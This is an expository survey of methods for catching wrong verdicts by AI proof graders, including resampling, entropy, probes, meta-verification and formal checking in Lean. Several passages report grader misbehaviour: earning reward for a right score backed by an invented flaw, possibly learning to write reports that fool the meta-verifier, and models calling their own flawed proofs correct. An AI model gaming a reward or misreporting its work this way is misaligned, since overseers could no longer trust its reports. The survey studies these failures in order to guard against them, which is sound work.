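Running a grader again can sometimes expose a hallucinated judgement, because a grader that invents an error on one run often writes a different report on the next. This does not help when the grader makes the same error every time, which seems to be what usually happens on difficult proofs. A grader's stated confidence and its internal activity also give some indication of whether a verdict is right, but in tests so far, checks based on either have missed many wrong verdicts.

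### Running the grader again

SelfCheckGPT, introduced by Potsawee Manakul and colleagues in 2023, is an early method for detecting hallucination without looking inside the model. It uses the variation between a model's answers to the same prompt. The user generates an answer, then several more from the same prompt, and checks each sentence of the first against the others. A sentence is probably sound if the other answers support it, and suspect if they contradict it or never mention it.

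Liu and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models with Self-Consistency-Based Hallucination Detection*, apply the same idea to single mathematical statements. They score a statement by the share of sampled solutions that contain it, counting rewordings as the same statement. Correct statements may score low when a solution uses an unusual method, because other solutions may not contain them. The method suits grading reports better because they all discuss the same proof.

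Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used to detect unstable answers, measures how far a whole set of answers disagrees. The user samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose a grader writes ten reports on the induction proof that never checks n = 1. The grader rejects the proof every time but names three different errors across the ten reports.

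| Error named | Reports | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proof never checks n = 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| k² + 2k + 1 is not equal to (k + 1)² | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| The next odd number after 2k − 1 is not 2k + 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten reports named the same error and ln 10, about 2.30, if each named a different one. The entropy of the verdicts is 0, because every verdict is "invalid". Someone who recorded only the verdicts would see perfect agreement, although four of the ten reports are based on an invented error.

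The entropy describes the ten reports together. The share of reports that make a given complaint is more useful for judging that complaint, and here the two false complaints have the lowest shares. But neither measure shows which complaints are correct. If six reports had objected to the correct algebra and three had named the missing check, the entropy would still be 0.90. A proof with three real errors could also produce three groups of accurate reports.

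Grouping the reports also takes some judgement. "The algebra is wrong" follows from "k² + 2k + 1 is not equal to (k + 1)²", but the second doesn't follow from the first. The strict rule therefore puts a vague report and a precise one into different groups, even when both are about the same line.

### How well uncertainty predicts errors

Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty, including semantic entropy, on four tasks and three small open models. They evaluated each method by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen bad answer a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen good one. A method no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

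The results varied widely and were often weak. When Llama-2-13B wrote from supplied documents, the number of tokens in its answer predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.75, while the best uncertainty estimator reached 0.69. Length worked well in that setting because longer answers contained more hallucinations.

The estimators that did best on one task were often not the best on another. For a given model, the agreement between rankings of the estimators on different tasks averaged 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. None of the tasks involved grading or long reasoning, and the models are several years old. The study is mainly a reason not to assume that a method that works on factual questions will work on proofs.

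Naik and colleagues ran each grader three times on the same olympiad proofs with the same prompt, and defined its self-consistency as the share of proofs on which all three verdicts agreed. The smaller open models were not far behind the frontier models in balanced accuracy, but were up to about 25% behind in self-consistency. More reasoning made all the models more self-consistent.

A steady grader is therefore not necessarily much more accurate than an unsteady one. For example, a grader that rejects every proof is perfectly steady but wrong about every correct proof.

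Changing the prompt between runs exposed more errors than repeating it. Naik and colleagues noticed that when graders accepted flawed proofs, they often repeated the flawed reasoning or made up the missing argument. One of their new prompts makes use of this habit by having the grader repair the proof, then reject it if the repair needed real changes. Hu and colleagues asked about a doubtful step on its own, which also changes the model's input and not just the random sampling.

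With twelve such prompts combined, GPT-OSS-120B identified the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone. These counts depend on GPT-5 Mini's description of each error, and the researchers checked only 15 of those descriptions. The prompts were also too harsh to use individually, and with some of them the model rejected more than a third of the correct proofs.

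For their final grader, the researchers therefore ran one general prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accepted a proof if at least 8 of the 12 runs accepted it. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. Running the best single prompt 12 times scored lower on both measures, even though the researchers picked its voting threshold after seeing the results.

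### Accepting a proof only if every run accepts it

Pessimistic verification runs a grader several times and rejects the proof if any run finds an error. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compare three versions:

- The simple version gives the grader the whole proof each time.
- The vertical version cuts the proof into short chunks and has the grader concentrate on one chunk per run.
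- The progressive version starts with the whole proof, then checks each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as a run finds an error.

With three rounds, the progressive version needs at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 runs. Obvious errors end the process early, so the compute-intensive close reading is used only on proofs that have passed a general check.

One run is allowed to overrule the others because subtle errors are easy to miss. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of finding the flaw in a certain proof. A majority of five runs then rejects the proof only 16% of the time, less often than a single run would, but at least one of the five finds the flaw 83% of the time. This is consistent with the failure of majority voting on hard olympiad proofs. Huang and colleagues also found that majority voting made almost no difference.

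Extra runs also give the grader more chances to invent a flaw in a valid proof, as with the 64 checks in DeepSeekMath-V2.

In practice, the trade-off was favourable. On 300 olympiad proofs, progressive verification lowered the share of valid proofs that GPT-5-mini accepted from 92% to 86%, but raised the share of invalid proofs that it rejected from about 68%, based on its published scores, to 84%.

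Kong and colleagues measured the effect of pessimism separately when they built the grader for ProverBench. The results on their 94 held-out proofs are below, alongside the rates that eight independent runs would have produced.

| | One run | Eight runs, all must accept | Eight runs if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | 79.4% | 19% |
| Invalid proofs rejected | 77.0% | 85.0% | over 99.9% |

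The 19% is 0.814 to the eighth power. The real figure fell only from 81.4% to 79%, so the grader must have accepted most valid proofs on nearly every run and rejected most of the rest just as consistently. The two-point fall is only a proof or two in so small a test, but the gap between 79% and 19% is far too large to be chance.

The grader's missed errors were somewhat less stable. The grader accepted 23% of the invalid proofs in a single run, and it accepted 15% in every one of eight runs. Requiring all eight runs to accept a proof thus removed about a third of the wrong acceptances.

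These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the extra runs were worth. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) uses a formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are equivalent to:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two votes. Any two runs must both accept a valid proof at least as often as all eight do, so at least 79.4% of the time. If the runs were independent, this would happen 0.814², or 66.3%, of the time. The correlation is therefore at least

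(0.794 − 0.663) / (0.814 × 0.186) ≈ 0.87

and eight runs are worth at most about 1.1 independent ones. The same calculation for invalid proofs gives a correlation of at least 0.55 and at most about 1.7 independent runs.

Different models also share errors, though apparently less so. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten different model judges, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. The tests used different material, so the comparison with the 0.87 is only a rough guide.

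A grader that keeps rejecting a proof labelled correct may also be right. Huang and colleagues examined by hand a number of proofs that progressive verification had rejected despite the dataset labelling them correct. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine identified a critical error that the annotators had missed, nine identified a minor one, and two were baseless. For Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 were baseless. Pessimistic verification therefore seems safe with a strong grader, but with a weak one it mostly produces rejections based on invented errors.

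### Asking the grader how sure it is

A cheaper method is to have the grader state its confidence along with the verdict. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026), seven open models graded students' answers in chemistry and other sciences against marking criteria. The researchers compared three measures of confidence:

- a score from 1 to 10 that the model stated;
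- the share of five runs that gave the majority verdict;
- the probability that the model gave to the token "yes" or "no" in its verdict.

They first measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the verdicts into bands by confidence. Stated confidence, the cheapest method, was the best calibrated, with an error of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for voting and 0.235 for token probability.

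Voting did badly because all five runs gave the same verdict in 89.5% of cases. The models' average accuracy on the three datasets was between 69% and 78%, so even if every split vote had produced a wrong verdict, about one in eight of the unanimous verdicts would still have been wrong.

Stated confidence was better calibrated, but it was still not good at identifying wrong verdicts. Its average AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.64, depending on the dataset and model size. For the larger models, token probability did slightly better on two of the three datasets.

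A more practical measure is the share of grades a teacher could accept without checking if up to 10% of those accepted may be wrong. With the larger models' stated confidence, that share was 31% on one set of short science answers, 17% on a set about electronics, and 4% on the long chemistry answers. With voting, it was less than 1% on every set.

Some current models also state far too much confidence, at least when predicting their own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that proved to be clearly stated and still open, its average forecast was a 62% chance of success, but it resolved nine (10%).

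Part of that gap comes from selecting problems with high forecasts, because many of those forecasts will be too high even if the model's forecasts are right on average over all problems. The order of the forecasts was still useful. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. Forecasting whether one can find a proof is a different task from judging a finished one, but both results suggest using a model's confidence to decide what to check first, not as a literal probability.

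### Reading the grader's internal activity

Probes, like those that Sun and colleagues used to look for signs of flawed reasoning, can also predict whether a grader's verdict is right. To train one, researchers need past verdicts that they know to be right or wrong. They record the grader's activations at the end of each report and fit the probe to predict which verdicts were right. On new work, the probe needs only one run of the grader, but it also needs access to the model's internals.

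The label used to train a probe matters. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) trains one probe to predict whether a program is correct and another to predict whether the model's verdict on it is correct. For a flawed program, the first probe should output "no" whatever the verdict, while the second should output "no" if the grader accepts the program and "yes" if it rejects it.

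In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes on judges that reason before choosing the better of two answers. The training data included mathematics, science and coding. The table gives the calibration errors for one judge, Llama 70B; lower is better.

| Test | Stated confidence | Majority of ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from the training benchmark, with objectively correct answers | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
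| JudgeBench, a harder test not used in training | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench, an easier test not used in training | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The probe did better than the judge's stated confidence on the harder tests and worse on the easy one. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the probe is cautious, whereas stated confidence is nearly always high, so it looks accurate when the judge is nearly always right.

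Low calibration error alone does not make a probe a good detector. If a judge is right 70% of the time, a probe that outputs 0.7 for every verdict is perfectly calibrated but does not separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Radharapu and colleagues do report that the verdicts with the highest probe confidence were more accurate than those with the highest confidence stated by the judges, but the probes gave high confidence to fewer verdicts.

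Evidence from mathematical reasoning is less encouraging. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), probes of the models' activations predicted whether two small Qwen3 models had solved hard problems correctly, but did only slightly better than a classifier that used just eleven features of the written text, such as how often the model rechecked its work. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.81, while the text classifier reached 0.78 for one model and 0.77 for the other.

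The researchers also restarted the model from many points in each failed attempt to find the step after which it almost never reached the right answer. In 81% of the larger model's failed attempts with such a step, the probe still gave the wrong answer at least a 50% chance of being correct.

No single probe located the step better than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the attempt. These models were solving problems, not grading them. If graders have a similar limit, a probe could mark a report as doubtful but not show which of its complaints was invented. The probes that Sun and colleagues trained on graders also did little better than chance on flawed solutions that the grader had accepted.

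### Errors that the grader repeats every time

If all ten reports on the induction proof had objected to its correct algebra, the entropy would have been 0, the same as if all ten had named the missing check. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude from multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge that hallucination detectors mostly detect whether a model is consistent, not whether it is correct. On one set of medical questions, rearranging the prompt changed more than half of the models' answers but barely changed their accuracy. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the models tended to repeat the same wrong answer however the researchers arranged the prompt.

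*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) measured how much harder repeated errors are to catch. It counted an error as self-consistent if a model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all gave the same wrong answer. On science questions, semantic entropy detected Llama-3.1-8B's other errors with an AUROC of 0.88 but its self-consistent errors with only 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The definition almost guarantees a score near or below 0.5, because answers that never vary have the lowest possible entropy. A probe that did not depend on variation between samples had a smaller drop in AUROC, from 0.92 to 0.79.

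Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors on these questions, but about as many self-consistent ones. If graders follow the same pattern, a growing share of their errors will be ones that rerunning them cannot reveal as they improve. The models in this test date from 2024 and answered short factual questions, so the pattern may not hold for current graders. The high correlation between runs in the test by Kong and colleagues is some evidence that it does.

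Other models usually did not share these self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. When Tan and colleagues had a second model read Llama-3.1-8B's answers and added a probe of the second model's activations, the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

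## How can a grader's claims be checked against something outside the grader?

A person or program can check a grader's claims against the text of the work, a reference solution, a calculation, a second model's judgement or a formal proof. These checks don't depend on whether the grader is consistent across runs, so they can expose errors it repeats every time. A text search takes almost no effort but shows only that a criticised line exists, while a formal proof settles whether a theorem is true, provided that the formal statement matches what the author meant.

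### Quoting the faulty line

A grader that must quote the line it objects to can't easily criticise a line that doesn't exist. Huang and Yang (2025) use this rule in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, where the same model writes a solution, checks it, and revises it. For each issue, the checker must quote the phrase or equation concerned and classify the issue as a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may be right but the support is incomplete.

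With this system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Huang and Yang did not measure how much the quotation rule contributed or how often the checker was wrong. They believe from long use that the checker seldom misses a critical error, and that when it reports one, the passage almost always needs some revision. Some of the justification gaps it reports are steps that mathematicians would consider nearly trivial.

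If a grader quotes the work it is grading, a program can search the work for the quoted words. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, applied this check to errors that GPT-5.5 had compiled from mathematicians' referee reports. Each error came with an excerpt from the proof, and they checked that every excerpt occurs exactly in the text.

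The search has to allow for differences in formatting, such as x² versus x^2, or it will reject accurate complaints. For handwritten work, the search usually runs on a transcript, so a complaint based on a minus sign that the transcriber misread will pass.

In the proof that n² − 1 is a multiple of 8 for odd n, the search would expose as false the complaint that the proof assumes k is even, unless the grader quoted "One of k and k + 1 is even" and misread it. It would not expose the complaint that k² + 2k + 1 is not equal to (k + 1)², because the induction proof does contain that equation. It also would not have stopped o3 from reporting a contradiction between two acid concentrations in a materials science paper, because both figures were in the paper and o3 had misinterpreted what they measured.

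When a proof is missing a step, the grader can quote the line that needed it. For the induction proof without a base case, that line is "The formula therefore holds for every n." Requiring quotes would also be useful when a grader accepts a proof. A grader that accepts the induction proof because "the author checks n = 1" would have to quote a check that isn't there. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1 could not have quoted the place where the solution about Henry's bike trip uses the 15 miles.

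Citations need a similar check against the works they refer to. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models prove 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science, with access to a fixed library of earlier work. Before grading, a separate step checks whether each result a proof cites matches the statement in its source. This catches a proof that cites a real paper for a lemma the paper does not contain. The grader still has to decide whether a cited lemma's conditions hold where the proof uses it.

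### Reference answers, marking schemes and specialised graders

Whether some complaints are valid depends on what the solver was allowed to leave out. One objection to the proof about n² − 1 was that it doesn't show that k or k + 1 is even. The proof does omit this step, so a text search or a calculation can't rule out the objection, but a marking scheme can if it allows solvers to use this fact without proof.

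In the study by Ma and colleagues, giving o3 both a marking scheme and a reference solution nearly removed its average bias when it graded olympiad proofs. But a reference answer can lead a grader to compare answers instead of reading the argument. In the physics experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, graders overlooked many errors when the researchers told them that wrong answers were correct.

In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) kept the comparison with a reference answer and added separate graders for the reasoning. They first turned proof problems into problems with short answers. For example, "prove that a + b ≥ 2√(ab)" becomes "find the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b". A program or model can easily compare the answer, 2, with the reference, but a good solution still has to prove the inequality.

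Five graders then check each solution. The researchers compared their judgements with human labels on 80 solutions.

| Grader | What it looks for | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | An answer that is not equivalent to the reference | 100% |
| Toy case | A general claim based only on examples, such as a = 1, b = 2, c = 3 | 91% |
| Logical gap | A missing step or an unjustified claim | 96% |
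| Approximation | A rounded number, such as 1.414 for √2, where the argument needs the exact one | 96% |
| Computation | Wrong arithmetic | 71% |

A single model that looked for all of these problems at once agreed poorly with the human labels. Narrow questions seem easier to grade, perhaps because each grader applies only one standard.

These accuracies are for each grader separately, but a solution counts as correct only if all five graders pass it. If their mistakes were independent, all five would be right on only about 60% of solutions. The combined verdict would be right more often than that for flawed solutions, because one justified rejection is enough to fail them. Sound solutions are at greater risk of a wrong verdict, because a single false alarm would also fail them.

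Grok 3 mini gave the right answer to 71.5% of 200 olympiad-level problems, but when its reasoning was graded too, only 6.0% of its solutions passed all five graders. Across the 29 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, an average of 85% of solutions failed the check for logical gaps and 6.8% failed the check for wrong arithmetic. Some of these failures must be false alarms, but checking only the final answers against a reference would clearly have missed many bad arguments.

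Specialised graders catch only the kinds of error their designers anticipated. None of the four graders that check reasoning mainly targets misapplied theorems or circular arguments, so these errors go undetected unless the grader for logical gaps happens to flag them.

### Testing the alleged error

Many of a grader's complaints are specific enough to check by calculation. The objection that 0 is not a multiple of 8 is false because 0 = 8 × 0. To test the objection that k² + 2k + 1 is not equal to (k + 1)², a program can evaluate both expressions at k = 0, 1 and 2. Both give 1, 4 and 9. Two quadratic expressions that agree at three values of k are identical, so the objection is false no matter how often the grader repeats it.

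A calculation can also confirm a grader's claim that a step is false. Huang and Yang's instructions to their checker include an example of a critical error, which is to infer from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. If A = 2, B = 1, C = 5 and D = 0, both premises hold, but A − C is −3 and B − D is 1, so the inference is invalid. A grader that reports a false step can often supply such numbers, and a program can check them without analyzing the proof.

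The grader that runs calculations was the least accurate of the five that Sheng and colleagues used. A language model picks out the arithmetic in a solution and writes it as Python code, which the computer runs. The computer rarely gets arithmetic wrong, so most of the errors presumably arise when the model selects and copies the expressions. If the model skips a faulty line or corrects it while copying, running the code won't reveal the mistake.

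Rounding can also cause errors. The program treats two numbers as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, it would accept 1.414 as equal to √2, since the difference is about 0.0002. Sheng and colleagues therefore encourage the model to use SymPy, a library for exact algebra, especially when a solution contains fractions or decimals.

When a flawed proof reaches a true conclusion, the error can be found by testing the argument but not by testing the conclusion. The olympiad proof with the false one-to-one matching, which GPT-5 accepted, reaches a true conclusion about even k, so checking that conclusion at even values would not reveal the error. But the argument never uses the assumption that k is even, so it would apply equally to k = 3, where the conclusion is false. Working through the argument at k = 3 exposes the bad step.

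A search that finds no counterexample proves much less than a search that finds one. It may have missed a counterexample, or the disputed claim may be true but unproved. For example, one proof that the circle is the shortest curve around a given area never shows that a shortest curve exists. Such a curve does exist, so no counterexample can be found, but the proof is still invalid without that step.

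### Having a second model check the report

When a grader complains that a justification is missing, a capable reader has to judge the complaint, and that reader may be another model. In meta-verification, a model receives the problem, the proof and the grader's report, and checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the verdict. This should be easier than grading from scratch, because the report already lists the places to check. Huang and Yang include a simple version as an optional step, in which the model reviews each reported issue and deletes the false ones before revising the solution.

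Shao and colleagues trained a model for this task, to close the loophole that let a grader earn full reward for a right score with an invented flaw. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a grader to predict experts' scores for proofs.
2. Experts read the grader's reports and rated each one 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings. It has to describe what is wrong with a report before rating it.
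4. They resumed training the grader, with the meta-verifier's rating as part of its reward.

A report gets a rating of 0 if all the flaws it alleges are unfounded, and 0.5 if only some are. If all the alleged flaws are real, or the report alleges none, the rating is 1, reduced to 0.5 if the report is inaccurately worded or its score does not match the flaws it found. The grader's new reward is a product:

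reward = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the report follows the required format and 0 otherwise. R_score is 1 minus the difference between the grader's score and the expert's, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. The table shows what different reports on the induction proof would earn if the expert gave the proof 0 and the meta-verifier made no mistakes.

| What the grader writes | Its score | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
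|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proof never checks n = 1, which is fatal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A line of algebra is wrong (it is correct) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these complaints | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| There are no issues | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness in the meta-verifier's instructions, which tell it to treat a report that finds no flaws as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors, and to ignore any praise in the report. A grader that wrote "the author checks n = 1" could therefore still get a full rating. During training, the expert's score makes up for this by reducing the reward to 0. A new proof has no expert score, so meta-verification can remove invented errors but can't correct missed errors or unfounded acceptances.

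The meta-verifier's average rating of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, while the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. The grader's stated reasons thus seem to have improved without any change in how well it judged the proofs. But the grader had been trained to earn high ratings from this same meta-verifier, so some of the rise may come from the grader learning to write reports whose flaws the meta-verifier misses. Experts' ratings of reports from before and after that training would be better evidence.

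The researchers used the same idea to make a model more honest about its own proofs. When a model wrote and assessed a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore weighted the proof's score at 0.76 in the reward and the quality of the self-assessment at 0.24. A wrong proof that scores 0 then earns 0.24 if the model accurately describes its flaws, and nothing if the model calls it perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

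Meta-verification also let Shao and colleagues label new training proofs without experts. The grader writes n reports on a proof, and the meta-verifier makes m checks of each report that contains a complaint. A report counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it. If at least k of the reports that give the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no report contains a legitimate complaint, the proof gets 1. Otherwise, the researchers discard the proof or pass it to an expert.

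Suppose n is 8 and k is 2. Three reports score a proof 0, and the other five find nothing wrong. If the meta-verifier confirms two of the three, the proof is labelled 0. If it confirms one, the proof is discarded or goes to an expert. If it confirms none, the proof is labelled 1, so invented complaints do not count against it.

This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues found that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but did not report the rate of agreement. The main danger is that every report misses the same flaw, because the proof then gets a label of 1 and the next grader is trained to accept the flaw. Generating more reports gives only limited protection, since repeated runs of a grader tend to make the same mistakes.

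The meta-verifier that Kong and colleagues used has an easier task because it can compare the grader's report with an expert's notes on the same proof. They used it to train the grader for ProverBench and tested the grader's verdicts on 94 held-out proofs after each change.

| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5% |
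| Rewards for verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
| Rewards for verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0% |
| The same, with more expert-labelled hard proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4% |
| The same, with repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1% |

Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts raised balanced F1 by 2.6 points, while adding repaired proofs to the training data raised it by 12.7. To make the repaired proofs, the researchers had models correct flawed proofs using experts' suggestions, then kept about 1,200 that strong models accepted. Most of the expert-labelled proofs were flawed, so a grader trained on them alone had learned to reject too many proofs. The table covers only verdicts, so it does not show whether rewarding reasons made the grader's reasons more accurate.

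### Splitting a proof into blocks

Long proofs are hard to grade partly because a reader has to remember what each earlier result said. Pseudo-formalization, a method introduced by Barkallah and colleagues, rewrites a proof as a set of blocks. Each block states its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them, all in ordinary language. The rewritten proof also records which blocks rely on which others. These links may not form a loop, because the proof would then be circular.

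A model rewrites the proof as a set of blocks, and can then compare the new version with the original and correct any discrepancies. Next, the model checks each block separately, assuming the blocks that it depends on are correct. A final step turns the list of errors into a verdict, based on how strict the user wants to be. The researchers run the process several times and accept a proof only if it passes every time.

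An example is a flawed solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. One block of the solution shows that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later block uses this as if it showed that all the nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. When the model checked the later block, it was given the exact wording of the earlier result and detected the difference.

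Barkallah and colleagues compared pseudo-formalization with a model that graded the original proofs directly. On the olympiad-level solutions from *Hard2Verify*, both approaches found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs with the small model GPT-5.4 mini, but pseudo-formalization flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof as wrong.

A second test used 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected. Pseudo-formalization found more of these errors than direct grading and raised fewer other objections. But after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors and reported several others per paper, some of which may be real. A grader also gets credit in this test for naming the right lemma, even if its objection to the lemma is wrong.

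The referee reports compiled by GPT-5.5 allowed a stricter test, in which the grader also had to give the right reason. The reports cover 16 attempted proofs of research-level problems, with 24 errors in all. The researchers used GPT-5.5 for both methods and told it to look for counterexamples, check cited results online, and check that each proof addressed the assigned problem.

| Method, single run | Share of known errors found | Share of reported errors that were right |
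|---|---|---|
| Direct grading | 54% | 76% |
| Pseudo-formalization | 66% | 77% |

The difference is about three errors out of 24, so this test alone would not be convincing. More runs raised the share of errors that pseudo-formalization found to 71%, but barely improved direct grading. The advantage also appears in the two larger tests, so it is probably real.

The greatest risk is in the rewriting. A model that rewrites the induction proof might add that the case n = 1 is obvious, which would hide the flaw before anyone checked for it. It could also misstate a correct step, which would lead to a false complaint about the original. Comparing the two versions reduces these risks, but models make the comparison and check the blocks. Pseudo-formalization therefore makes errors easier to find but doesn't guarantee that an accepted proof is correct.

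### What a formal proof settles

A formal proof can be checked without relying on the model's judgement. Mathematicians rewrite a proof as code in Lean, the most widely used language for such proofs in mathematics, and Lean verifies it, which reduces the need for repeated checking by hand (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). Lean's kernel, a small program at its centre, checks every inference. A language model may write the code, but the kernel will still reject an invalid step. Lean's creator, de Moura, points out in *Lean* (2026) that users can also export a proof and have it checked independently.

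Lean would reject the induction proof because it lacks a base case. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the missing case is that the sum of no numbers equals 0², which is easy to prove. For the false formula n² + 5, the author would have to prove that 0 = 5, and Lean's kernel would reject any proof of that, however persuasive the rest of the argument.

A file can pass Lean's checks without proving everything it appears to prove. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post about results that OpenAI released in August 2026, describes several shortcuts that make this possible. The word "sorry" marks an unfinished proof, and Lean allows later results to build on it, with a warning. A command called native_decide uses the compiler for part of the checking, so the reader must trust much more code than Lean's kernel. An author can also declare new axioms. A program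 can search for all of these, and noze found none of them in the ten main files.

It is harder to tell whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. For example, the claim that a − b ≥ 0 for all whole numbers a and b is false in ordinary arithmetic, since 3 − 5 = −2. But in Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 and the kernel would accept a proof of the claim. A statement can also have conditions that nothing satisfies, and then any conclusion follows.

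Yang and colleagues screened for such problems when they had models write Lean versions of their 398 theorem statements. Each version had to compile without placeholders or untrusted axioms. A model then translated it back into English without seeing the original, and two other models had to agree that the translation matched the original. They also checked for statements that were trivial or had impossible conditions. Only 221 statements (55.5%) passed, and the researchers call even these provisional. Translating back can miss the kind of problem that subtraction causes, because the English version of the false claim above would probably read just like the original.

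A correct formal proof of a theorem refutes a grader's claim that the theorem is false. It may not settle a claim that line 7 of the written proof does not follow, because the formal proof may take another route or use a corrected version of line 7. To settle that claim, someone has to formalise the step from the premises available at that point in the written proof. A failed attempt does not show that the step is wrong, because the step may depend on mathematics that nobody has yet written in Lean.

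### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 shows why formal checking matters. Barkallah and colleagues point out that formalising a research result can take experts months or years. OpenAI had not formalised every result in the release. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI warned in its notes that some of the unformalised results might contain errors.

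OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two depended on. At least one of the three concerned Weil classes, a topic in algebraic geometry.

The sign error alone does not show whether any of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. But they are very unlikely to have had complete formal proofs of the results they claimed. With such proofs, the results would still be proved, and OpenAI could have corrected the written arguments instead of withdrawing the papers. Any Lean code they did have must have covered only part of the argument, relied on an unproved assumption, or proved a different statement.

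When a manuscript has a complete formal proof, a reader can know that the formal theorem is true without searching every line for a sign error. The reader still has to compare that theorem, and every definition it uses, with the claim in the paper. A model can help with the comparison, but it may make the same kinds of mistakes as any other grader.

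## How should a grader be tested before its scores are used?

A good test includes both correct work and work with known errors, and it checks the grader's reasons as well as its verdicts. It measures how often the grader accepts valid work and how often it rejects invalid work. These rates let one estimate how many of the grader's acceptances are right and what share of a new batch is actually valid. Both estimates can be badly wrong if the new batch differs from the test work.

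### Correct and flawed versions of the same work

A tester can write two versions of the induction proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n², one that checks n = 1 and one that doesn't, and show them to the grader one at a time. A competent grader accepts the complete version and rejects the incomplete one. A grader that rejects everything wrongly rejects the complete version, but it would score 100% on a test of only flawed proofs.

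*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models on 114 pairs of circuit designs written in the hardware language Verilog. Both designs in a pair had the same specification, but simulations confirmed that only one worked. The models judged each design without running it.

| Model | Faulty designs accepted | Correct designs rejected | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 94.7% |
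| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% |

GPT-4.1 rejected more than half of the correct designs, so engineers would soon ignore its warnings. Yet it would look better than Claude Haiku 5.5 if both were tested only on faulty designs.

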